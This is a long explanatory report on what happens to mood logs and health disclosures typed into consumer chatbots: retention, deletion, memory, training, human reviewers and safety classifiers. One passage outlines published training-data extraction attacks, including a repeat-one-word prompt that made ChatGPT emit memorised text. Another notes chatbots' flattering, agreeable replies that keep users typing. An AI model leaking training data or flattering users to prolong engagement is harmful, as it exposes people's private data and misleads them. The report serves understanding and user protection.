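# Telling an AI chatbot how you feel: privacy, data security and health-data law

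## What do people tell chatbots about their feelings, and who do they think protects it?

General-purpose assistants are chatbots that companies sell to the public for any task. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. People use them to draft emails and fix code, and many of the same people also tell them about their moods, diagnoses, medication and worst nights. The companies did not design these products as health services and are not licensed to run one, yet some of the conversations they store contain the kind of detail found in a therapist's notes. A company's own practices and the laws that apply to it determine what happens to those conversations, and users are often wrong about both.

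Ruth, an invented user, opens a chatbot on her phone each night before bed and types a mood score out of ten, her hours of sleep, her antidepressant dose and a line about her boss. A typical entry is "4/10, five hours, 100 mg, he moved my deadline again". She rarely asks a question. After a few months the chat has become a mood log, a running record of feelings, sleep, symptoms or medication.

People tend to put every worry about a log like this under the one word "privacy", but several different things can go wrong with it, and each has its own name:

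- Privacy is Ruth's control over who learns what about her, and for what purpose.
- Security is the protection of the log against people who have no permission to see it, such as hackers.
- Confidentiality is the duty of someone who has received a secret to keep it, like the duty a therapist owes a patient.
- Retention is how long the company keeps the log, including after Ruth deletes it.
- Secondary use is anything the company does with the log beyond answering her, such as training a model on it, giving it to staff to review or choosing advertisements by it.
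- Inference is working out a fact that Ruth never stated, for instance a depressive episode from three weeks of short nights.
- De-identification is the removal of details that point to her, such as her name, her account number and her employer.
- Re-identification is linking the stripped record back to her by name.

Excellent security does not stop a company from using a chat log to sell advertising. Thieves can also steal logs that the company never uses for training.

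### How many people do this

Surveys and company logs give answers that differ by a factor of ten or so, and both can be right.

The best figures for American adults come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation whose panel represents the whole adult population. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, about half of whom use chatbots. A Pew chart from that survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that 10% of adults, or roughly one chatbot user in five, use them for emotional support or advice. It also shows that 4% of adults use them for companionship, a group that may overlap with the first, and 20% for medical advice. Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives 20% for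 people aged 18 to 29, 13% for those aged 30 to 49, and 2% for those aged 65 and over.

More people bring questions about health. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 about eight health-related reasons for using chatbots, and 34% chose at least one. The figure was 20% in February, but much of the increase is probably due to wording, because the June questionnaire named specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, while the February one asked about "medical advice".

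The share is higher in studies that count only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes research by the psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval in which nearly a third of adult users had sought emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 24% to 48.7% of users in other surveys.

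*About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) covers a separate Pew survey of teenagers, which also found that 16% use chatbots for casual conversation. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had tried a chatbot, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026), though trying a chatbot is very different from confiding in one.

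The companies instead count messages or conversations. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reported that only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's researchers called this share "fairly small" and contrasted it with research that ranks therapy among the core uses of such chatbots, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Anthropic's equivalent figure, summarised in *Claude for Affective Use*, was 2.9% of more than 4.5 million Claude conversations. A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance, including on careers and money, in about 6% of a random million conversations. Health and wellness made up 27% of those, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, or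 about 1.6% of all conversations.

Ruth's example shows how the survey and log figures can both be right. Suppose she sends forty messages a day about work and one about her mood. A survey would count her as someone who uses a chatbot for emotional support, but only one in 41 of her messages in the logs, or 2.4%, would be about her mood. An analysis of the logs may also miss that message. Anthropic counted a conversation as "affective" when an emotional or psychological need motivated a personal exchange, such as counselling or companionship, and a bare line of numbers might not qualify. OpenAI's study had a wider category, "expressing", for messages in which people share how they feel or otherwise want no particular result. ITPro's figures imply that a little over a tenth of messages fell into this category, although by no means all of those are about feelings.

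OpenAI counts more than 230 million people worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. OpenAI has also estimated that about 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. Diel and colleagues point out that this estimate comes from the company's own classifiers, software that sorts messages by topic.

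These log figures themselves come from a secondary use of people's conversations. OpenAI analysed 100,000 "de-identified" conversations from free and paid consumer accounts for one of its data releases. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) observed that the shift towards personal topics in those conversations could help the company's new advertising business.

### Why people tell a chatbot things they keep from other people

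Most of the evidence on motives comes from two interview studies. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid research site, and held the interviews, which lasted about 45 minutes each, in August and September 2024. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it, and raised the subject only after asking how and why each person used the chatbot. Three researchers sorted the transcripts by theme. They had stopped finding new themes after 17 interviews, and found none in the last four.

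Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed a similar group for longer. Their 18 participants, also Americans, used a chatbot at least weekly for their emotional health. All 18 gave an interview, and over six months smaller groups of seven or eight kept a four-week diary, joined focus groups or returned for an exit interview.

Judgement comes up repeatedly in both studies. One of Vecchione's participants felt no shame in front of the chatbot but felt judged by people, even knowing that they were not judging. Others did not want to be the friend who always has problems. A young woman in Kwesi's study felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it is not a person. This discomfort extends beyond a few interviewees, since Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of all American adults say they use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable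 talking about.

Availability, including price, matters as much. Ten of Kwesi's 21 participants described professional help as too expensive or otherwise inaccessible, and Vecchione's participants described waiting lists lasting months and therapy that ended when their job did. Usage logs are consistent with these accounts. Seven in ten of the health messages that Americans send to ChatGPT arrive outside clinic hours, according to an OpenAI executive quoted by Willison (2026). Nearly 600,000 a week come from "hospital deserts", places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. On Claude, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) lists emotional support and medical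 questions among the topics that grow.

The third reason is the replies, which are warm, tend to agree, and often end with another question, so the user keeps typing. Vecchione and colleagues found that most participants had not set out to discuss their feelings. They came for help with work or planning and slid into personal matters, and one could not remember when it had started. A user who drifts this way, as Ruth might have after a question about a spreadsheet, never actually decides to give health information to a technology company.

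Neither study measured how much more people disclose to a chatbot than to a friend or doctor. Both interviewed people who already confide in a chatbot, so they can show why these people do so but not how common their reasons are. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that fewer than one in five gave fear of judgement as a reason for not using one, while concern about data privacy was the second most common major reason, after lack of interest.

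### Who users think is protecting them

Seven of the 21 participants in Kwesi's study believed that health-privacy rules such as HIPAA covered their chats. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the American law on how doctors, hospitals and insurers handle patients' records. The participants were mistaken, because HIPAA binds only those organisations and their contractors, which ordinarily excludes companies that offer consumer chatbots.

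One woman had always signed confidentiality papers when she saw a therapist, and assumed that the terms she clicked through for ChatGPT contained the same promise. A man who used Gemini and Copilot reasoned that health information is sensitive whoever receives it, so the same law should protect it everywhere. That is a sensible way to design a law, and some other legal systems come closer to it, but HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the record. Kwesi and colleagues argue that the confusion arose partly because participants took the chatbots' human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability.

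Not knowing the details was much more common than the specific mistake about HIPAA. Seventeen of the 21 participants had only vague ideas of how a company might store or use what they typed, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. Thirteen feared that chat logs could reach employers, insurers or other third parties, and five worried mainly about hackers. Some misunderstandings persisted even when people were careful. One participant had changed a ChatGPT setting to keep her messages from training the model. The study describes that setting as disabling message retention, but switching off either training or retention need not affect the other.

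About half the group took precautions, and most of them left out names and dates or disguised their identity. One woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old character, then spoke through that character. Eleven people took no precautions. Some trusted the company, five thought resistance was pointless, and five liked the idea that their troubles might improve the system for others. Seven of the eleven saw a possible harm but put immediate relief first.

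Kwesi and colleagues also noticed that several people guarded their bank details far more closely than information about their feelings. One man who would not burden his wife with his worries about his weight thought a hacker would find them dull. The researchers call this "intangible vulnerability", because people undervalue emotional disclosures when the damage is harder to picture than a stolen credit card. Ruth's nightly entry names a drug dose and a manager she resents, and an employer or an insurer could draw conclusions from either, even if the entry looks harmless to her.

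These numbers don't generalize well as percentages. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample of 21, seven people holding a belief would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 17% and 55%. Prolific's members tend to be young and technically confident, participants described their own behaviour with no logs to check it against, and the interviews date from 2024. The study does establish that some regular users hold the HIPAA belief, and it shows the reasoning that leads them to it.

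Vecchione and colleagues give some reason to doubt that telling people the truth about chatbot privacy would be enough to protect them. Participants who knew a lot about chatbot data practices were not reliably more worried about privacy or more careful. One reasoned that the companies would take her data whatever she did, so she might as well get some benefit from it. Those who did act could only use what the companies offered, such as a temporary chat mode or a service that needs no account. Several chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy terms at the time, but that protection lasts only as long as the terms stay the same.

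The paper concludes that users lack options more than information, so rules requiring companies to disclose their practices miss the problem. This is a hypothesis, since the study had 18 self-selected participants, and the team acknowledges that it began the work convinced that AI governance was inadequate. Still, seven people in Kwesi's study saw the risk and typed anyway, which also fits this conclusion. But a plain correction could help people who mistakenly think HIPAA protects them, because they have no reason to look for another option.

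Larger surveys suggest that the public is aware of the privacy risks and uneasy about them. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten American adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expect the opposite. Kikuchi and colleagues found that, among people who use chatbots for health, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with them, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable.

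### The same words in three settings

Much of the confusion arises because Ruth could type her entry into any of three products that look alike on a phone but fall under different rules.

She uses a consumer account, which is a personal account covered by the company's privacy policy, with no contract between the company and a hospital or employer. Paying for a subscription does not change that. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) groups ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves.

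Ruth could instead use OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, a feature inside the same assistant that invites people to connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. OpenAI promises dedicated encryption, separation from other chats and no training of its foundation models on what users share there. These protections differ from those of an ordinary chat, but they are company promises, and HIPAA does not apply. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told The Record that medical records lose HIPAA's protection when moved into the feature and that OpenAI can change its terms at any time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, worried about whether health chats would stay separate from the rest of ChatGPT's memory as the company turns to advertising. Ruth would get better safeguards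 here, but she would probably share much more than the dose in her log, since a linked medical record holds years of diagnoses.

Or her clinic could supply the tool. If the clinic falls under HIPAA and a software company runs the chatbot on its behalf, Ruth's entries become protected health information, the identifiable health information that the law covers, and the company must sign a contract to protect them. Her clinician may then be able to read the line about her boss, which she might not want. A committee of the American Psychiatric Association has proposed a standard label for mental health technology, like the one on packaged food, in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026). The label would state, among other things, where a product stores data, which third parties receive it, whether it handles protected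 health information in line with HIPAA and how much control the clinician has. Developers would fill it in voluntarily, and nobody has yet tested whether patients or clinicians make better choices with it.

If Ruth herself downloads an app with "therapy" in its name, she should usually expect the rules of a consumer account, because the app is not a clinic's tool. She may not learn much from its privacy documents. Moon and colleagues cite a review of AI mental-health apps in which 68% had a public privacy policy and only 11.2% mentioned using people's health data to train AI.

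## How long is a conversation kept, and what does deleting it do?

Ruth has an ordinary consumer ChatGPT account, so how long her mood log lasts depends largely on OpenAI's own rules. Each entry is stored in several places, which OpenAI clears on different schedules, and pressing delete removes it from only some of them.

### Where one entry goes

Suppose Ruth types "4/10, five hours, 100 mg, he moved my deadline again" and presses send. Her phone sends the text to OpenAI's servers, along with some technical data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, lists the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the device type and the time of the request. OpenAI also uses the IP address to work out roughly where the user is.

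The servers generate a reply, and OpenAI saves the exchange in Ruth's account history, the list of past chats she can scroll through. If ChatGPT's memory feature is on, the system may also store a fact from the entry, such as the drug dose, separately from that history.

Ruth can't see the remaining copies. OpenAI may keep some conversations for safety reasons, such as dealing with abuse of the service. It also makes backups and passes personal data to outside service providers, including those for hosting, cloud computing, customer support and safety. These providers may handle the data only on OpenAI's instructions. The European policy gives no separate retention period for these providers.

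OpenAI is no more specific about backups of consumer accounts. Its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives a backup period only for large business customers, whose deleted files may stay in backups for up to 30 additional days. For everyone else, the company promises deletion "from its systems" within 30 days, which ought to include backups, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

An entry can also go to a company other than OpenAI. Other people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and some of these use "actions", which send data to an outside service. If Ruth used a mood-tracking GPT with actions, the outside service would receive her entries under its own privacy policy. OpenAI warns in *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* that such a service might keep data for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes. Deleting the chat in ChatGPT would not oblige the service to delete its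 copy.

### Saved chats and the 30-day rule

OpenAI stores a saved chat until Ruth deletes it, even if she never opens it again. Archiving a chat removes it from the main list but doesn't change how long the company keeps it. People who archive a painful conversation may think they have done more than hide it.

When Ruth deletes a chat, ChatGPT removes it from her account view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. She can also delete every chat at once from the settings menu, including those inside projects (folders for related chats and files), according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

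OpenAI makes three main exceptions to the 30 days:

- **De-identified copies.** If a user lets OpenAI train models on her chats, the company may already have removed identifying details from a copy and separated it from her account. Deleting the chat does not delete that copy. Presumably OpenAI can no longer tell whose it is, although whether anyone could work that out is a question for later in the report.
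- **Security.** OpenAI may keep data for longer to deal with fraud and abuse. If it bans an account or a piece of content for breaking its usage policies, it may retain that material, and the European policy sets no maximum.
- **Legal duties.** If OpenAI receives a valid subpoena (a legal demand for evidence), it may keep the data for as long as the obligation lasts. A court can also suspend deletion for many users at once, as an American court did to OpenAI in 2025.

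OpenAI also keeps payment records for accounting, and when someone asks it to erase personal data, it keeps a record of the request to show that it complied. People covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, have a legal right to make that request.

The de-identified copy is the exception most likely to affect Ruth. A mood score and a complaint about a boss are unlikely to break a usage policy, and most people's chats never come up in a court case. But a training setting called "Improve the model for everyone" applies to ordinary personal accounts, and many people never look at it. The saved chat stays in the account whether the setting is on or off, but the setting affects whether a de-identified copy can outlast the chat. It's worth switching off before the log begins, because switching it off later may not bring back copies that OpenAI has already separated from the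 account.

An employer that runs a ChatGPT workspace can set its own retention policy for work accounts, and administrators may be able to read what employees type. If Ruth kept her log there, her employer might be able to read her complaints about her boss.

### Temporary chats

Conversations in ChatGPT's temporary chat mode do not appear in the user's history or create memories, and OpenAI does not use them to train models. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

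If Ruth had logged her sleep in a new temporary chat every night for the past three months, OpenAI would now hold about 30 entries at most and would delete the oldest each day. It holds all 90 or so from her saved chat. But with temporary chats, ChatGPT couldn't compare this week's sleep with last month's, and that comparison is what makes the log useful to her. She could keep the record in a paper notebook and use a temporary chat only when she has a question about it.

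Before the first message in temporary mode, the user chooses between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized", and she can't change this once the conversation has started. A personalised temporary chat can draw on existing memories, so it may bring up her antidepressant even if she hasn't mentioned it that night. If she saves the chat because a reply was helpful, it becomes a regular chat with no expiry date, and her usual memory and training settings apply from then on.

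Neither mode switches off OpenAI's safety features. In what the company calls rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations to respond more safely, even if the user has turned off memory and personalisation. This could matter a good deal to someone who once described a crisis to ChatGPT. OpenAI does not state how long it keeps this context in its help pages on memory and temporary chat.

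### Files and connected apps

Deleting a conversation may not delete the files uploaded to it. ChatGPT can save a separate copy of a file in an area called Library or Space, depending on the account, and that copy remains after the chat is deleted. So if Ruth uploaded a spreadsheet from her sleep tracker or a photo of a prescription label, she has to delete it there as well. Files in a project stay until she deletes them or the project.

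Details that ChatGPT takes from a connected app stay in the chat after the app is disconnected. If it read an email from her pharmacy through Gmail, for example, disconnecting Gmail stops further access, but she has to delete the conversation to remove the details it used.

### Memory, or how a fact outlives its chat

ChatGPT's memory carries information from one conversation to another, so Ruth doesn't have to explain every night who "he" is. It can also store a sentence such as "Ruth takes 100 mg of an antidepressant and has trouble with her manager" separately from the chats in which she said so.

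OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several kinds of memory. Saved memories are details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember, or that ChatGPT saves by itself as useful context. OpenAI stores them separately from the chat history. A setting called "Reference chat history" lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations more loosely, and what it takes from them changes over time. Newer versions also keep a continually updated summary of the user. Not every account has all of these.

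If Ruth deletes a chat, a saved memory made from it can remain, and deleting that memory leaves every mention of her medication in her old chats. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from whatever is still in her history. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then to check the memory summary, archived chats, Library files and connected apps.

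A fact is harder to remove from ChatGPT when it is part of a log. Most people mention a fact such as a new address once or twice, but Ruth has typed her dose about 90 times. If she started a new chat each month, deleting only the first chat and the memory would leave two chats from which ChatGPT could learn the dose again.

Some of the controls also do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up, but deletes nothing. Locking a chat stops new messages in it from influencing regular chats, but doesn't remove what ChatGPT already remembers. Ruth can't confirm that something is gone by reading the memory summary, because OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may leave out details.

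OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. If Ruth turns off "Reference chat history", the company schedules the information it derived from her past chats for deletion within 30 days, but does not delete the chats themselves.

ChatGPT may use details it remembers from a chat to write better web searches. OpenAI's example is using a dietary preference to find a restaurant, but a remembered diagnosis could presumably shape a search in the same way. The search partner handles what it receives under its own terms.

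### How the other companies compare

Anthropic, Google and Meta have the same kinds of copies to manage and have chosen quite different periods. The table covers consumer accounts only.

| Company | Default period | If the user allows training | Chats flagged or read by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | De-identified copies may survive deletion, with no stated limit | May be kept longer for security, with no stated limit |
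| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 2 years for the chat, up to 7 years for its safety scores |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | The same, since one setting controls both | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No fixed period | No separate period | No fixed period |

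Anthropic's figures come from its *How long do you store my data?*. The five-year period applies to people who let the company use their chats to improve Claude, and only to chats they start or resume after turning that setting on. If someone like Ruth kept her whole log in one Claude chat and turned the setting on in the third month, her next entry would resume the chat, and the five years would seem to apply to the older entries too.

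Anthropic promises not to train future models on a chat that the user has deleted. That promise doesn't cover models it has already trained or training runs already in progress, and Anthropic doesn't state whether it removes the de-identified copy before the five years are up. When a user sends a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the data attached to that feedback for a separate period of five years.

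The two-year and seven-year periods in the table apply when Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy. The scores are the systems' ratings of the chat, which Anthropic may keep for five years after deleting the chat itself.

Google is the only one of the four that deletes ordinary chats by default. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the "Keep Activity" setting controls both whether Google saves chats and whether it may train on them. With the setting off, Google does not train on new chats unless the user sends feedback, and it keeps them for 72 hours. It keeps temporary chats for the same period, whereas OpenAI keeps them for 30 days. Turning the setting off does not remove older chats, which the user has to delete separately.

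Google staff and contractors read a subset of chats to improve the service, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years. Deleting the activity in the user's account doesn't remove them, because Google disconnects them from the account before sending them to contractors. When a user gives feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats, which can be more than the user meant to share. If Ruth marked one clumsy reply as unhelpful, she could send her whole evening's conversation to a reviewer. These are the rules as of May 2026, and Google updated the page that describes them again in October.

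Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) is the vaguest of the four. Meta decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis", considering what the feature is for, Meta's legal duties and purposes such as preventing harm. Users of the Meta AI app can delete all their chats. Meta lists what they will then no longer see in the app but gives no deadline for removing the data from its systems. Posts a user has made public stay up. Memory is again separate, and Meta warns that its assistant may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has recently chatted about it.

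But Meta also makes the strongest promise of the four that a conversation will leave no copy. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announces Incognito Chat, which is to arrive in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app over several months. Meta says it doesn't save these conversations and processes them in a secure environment where even its own staff can't read them. It also says that operators of other apps can still see the questions and answers in their private modes. That contrast is partly fair, since OpenAI and Google both acknowledge keeping temporary chats for a while, but the claim about the secure environment is Meta's own.

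Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Meta is making privacy central to Muse, its new personal assistant, and will soon offer an option under which the company has no access to users' data. But Muse allows training on people's interactions by default, and some of its protections do not extend to Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app.

Companies also change these periods. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) introduced its five-year period and gave existing users until October 8 of that year to decide whether their chats could be used for training. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The new period applied only to new or resumed chats, but people who picked Claude in early 2025 for its privacy terms, as some in Vecchione and colleagues' study did, had to review those terms again within the year.

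### Ruth deletes three months of entries

Suppose that today, 5 December 2026, Ruth deletes the chat that holds her log. It contains about 90 entries, the first from early September. She has had memory and the training setting on throughout. In October she uploaded a spreadsheet from her sleep tracker, which ChatGPT saved to her Library.

**Gone at once**

- The chat disappears from her history, and she can't get it back. If she wants the record for her doctor, she should copy it out first.

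**Gone by 4 January 2027**

- OpenAI deletes its stored copy of the chat, unless one of the exceptions applies. By then the oldest entry will have existed for about four months.
- Any details that ChatGPT had pulled into the chat from a connected app go with it.

**What may remain**

- A saved memory of her dose or her manager, because OpenAI stores it separately. It stays until she deletes it, and a log of the deleted memory may last another 30 days.
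- The spreadsheet, because it is in her Library. It stays until she deletes it there.
- De-identified copies of some entries, because she had allowed training. OpenAI gives no end date for these, and she can't delete them herself.
- Anything that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons, for as long as the reason lasts.
- Entries that went to an outside service through a GPT's actions, under that service's own rules.
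- Her own copies, such as screenshots or an export of her data, which OpenAI can't reach.

She can delete the memory and the spreadsheet in a few minutes if she knows to look for them. It makes sense to delete them on the same day as the chat, and to check for older or archived chats that mention the same things, so that ChatGPT can't pick up those details again.

Deleting the log on other services would leave different data behind. On Claude, if Ruth had allowed training, a de-identified copy of an entry from today could last until December 2031. On Gemini, if a reviewer read part of the log this month, Google could keep a copy until as late as December 2029, although the chat itself would have expired after 18 months even if Ruth had done nothing. On Meta AI, the chat would disappear from the app, but she would have no date by which Meta must erase it.

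## What else does the company use the conversation for?

Some copies of Ruth's log outlast the chat because OpenAI has other uses for them. The company may train its models on her conversations, let staff and contractors read them, and check them for abuse. If she is on one of the cheaper plans, it may also use them to choose advertisements. She can refuse most of this, but the settings are in different places, and none of them turns off the safety checks.

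### Training the next model

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text more accurately or produces replies that people rate more highly. Real conversations are useful for training because they show what people ask for and where the replies disappoint them.

Training is on by default for personal accounts, free or paid, so Ruth has to find the setting and turn it off if she doesn't want her chats used. OpenAI explains in its guide to consumer data that it may use prompts, replies, images and files to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. It does not train on chats from business, education and healthcare workspaces unless the organisation, such as a hospital, opts in.

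Her log is eligible for training because she has a personal account, left "Improve the model for everyone" on and didn't use temporary chats. OpenAI says only that it "may" train on such chats, and it has hundreds of millions of other people's chats to choose from, so it might not use hers.

OpenAI says it tries to strip personal information from chats before reviewers rate them. It uses a model called Privacy Filter to do this, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Ruth's usual line would probably pass through unchanged, because it contains no name or number that points to her. If she once typed her boss's surname and the name of a small local clinic, the filter would have to recognise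 both in a dozen-word message.

### Can a model repeat what it was trained on?

Models mostly learn patterns, but they can also store passages word for word. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, until it reproduced hundreds of passages from its training text. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document each. Three years later a team led by Milad Nasr asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The chatbot eventually stopped and produced training text instead, and the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees.

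These experiments show that extraction is possible, but they don't measure the risk to Ruth. The models are several years old, and the extracted passages came from public text, much of it from the web. OpenAI also says in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that it trains its models not to retain personal information from users' chats. Even if a stranger got a model to produce Ruth's usual line, they wouldn't know whose it was.

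She would run a larger risk if she began every entry with her full name and date of birth. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, and after three months she would have typed the same line about 90 times. The filter should catch a name and a birth date, but it would have to do so in every entry.

### Why opting out doesn't reach back

Ruth can switch off the training setting in ChatGPT's data controls, or she can use OpenAI's privacy portal to ask the company not to train on her chats. Either is enough to opt out, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry. Opting out does not apply to data that OpenAI has already used.

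The reason is partly technical. Training on Ruth's messages adjusted the same numbers in the model, called weights, that millions of other texts adjusted, so the model has no entry for her that an engineer could look up and delete. The sure way to remove her messages' influence is to train the model again without them, which is far too expensive to do for one person.

Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026) argue in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* that a right to erasure loses practical force once a company has trained a model on someone's data, because the model persists after the person withdraws consent. This is a legal argument, not a measurement, but it is consistent with how trained models work.

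Larrauri and colleagues also object to the default. A human therapist who wants to record a session for teaching needs the patient's specific consent on a separate form, usually records less than one session a year, and must let the patient withdraw. Digital mental health platforms can record every session under terms that few people read. Larrauri and colleagues want platforms to ask for consent to training separately and in plain language, and to help people who refuse. Companies and health systems reply that this is infeasible and would slow innovation. Larrauri and colleagues concede that a separate form may put some users off. Their proposal concerns mental health platforms, but the case for it seems just as strong for Ruth, who never chose a mental health product.

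The training setting may also turn back on after a user turns it off. In September 2026, users on Hacker News reported finding it on again after app updates or changes of plan, while several in the EU said theirs had stayed off, according to The AI Downside. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The forum posts don't establish how common the problem is, and some users may have misremembered, but checking the setting after an update takes a few seconds.

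### The people who read the chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. The report drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts that 404 Media had seen. One aim of the programme, called Project Lily, was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with people. Someone in Ruth's position would benefit if that work succeeded, but it depends on strangers reading conversations like hers.

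The contractors don't see usernames, but Constantin says that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, and that it sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. So a reviewer who opened one of Ruth's chats about a spreadsheet might also learn that she takes an antidepressant. Even if the reviewer couldn't work out who she is from such details, she might not want them read.

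OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach reviewers, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. When 404 Media asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI didn't answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. A person who works with the prompts said of users, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

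OpenAI's help page gives four reasons why authorised staff and contractors may open a conversation:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to help a user who has contacted support, or to fix a fault in the product
- to handle legal matters
- to improve the models, unless the user has opted out

Turning off training therefore removes only the last reason. OpenAI says it logs all access to user content, limits access to people who need it and trains them in privacy first. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. That is sound advice for a bank password, but it is hard to follow in a mood log, where almost everything is sensitive.

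Users would probably care about how companies use their conversations more than their behaviour suggests. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts, but nearly half had discussed health with the chatbot.

Google and other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who have switched on its training setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. Meta contractors said in August 2025 that they had repeatedly seen personal data in Meta AI conversations, including phone numbers and email addresses. Two had seen selfies, according to *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025).

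Meta replied that it limits what contractors see. But a spokesperson also told Fortune (2025) that contractors may access certain personal information on projects about personalisation. Those projects depend on personal details, so removing them all would defeat their purpose.

### Safety checks, which have no off switch

OpenAI also uses conversations to detect fraud, illegal activity and misuse of its services. In systems like this, software does most of the sorting, and people can review what it flags. Similar software produced the company's estimate that about 0.15% of users show signs of severe distress, so OpenAI already sorts chats by how troubled the user seems.

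No training, memory or advertising setting stops these safety checks. OpenAI keeps even temporary chats for a while so that it can check them, and it sends selected content to outside providers for safety work and annotation (labelling examples by hand). There is a decent reason not to offer an opt-out, since the people most likely to use it would include those the checks are meant to find. Detection may also help a user in crisis.

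Mistakes are the main problem for someone like Ruth. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a classifier catches 90% of users in severe distress and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, were in severe distress, the classifier would catch 1,350 of them. It would also flag nearly 10,000 people who were not, so almost nine in ten flags would be wrong. A company can reduce the errors by having people check the flags, but those people would then read the users' messages.

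A company may also keep a flagged chat longer than an ordinary one, as Anthropic does, with periods of two and seven years. OpenAI reserves the right to disclose data to protect users or the public, which is one way a conversation could reach the police or a parent.

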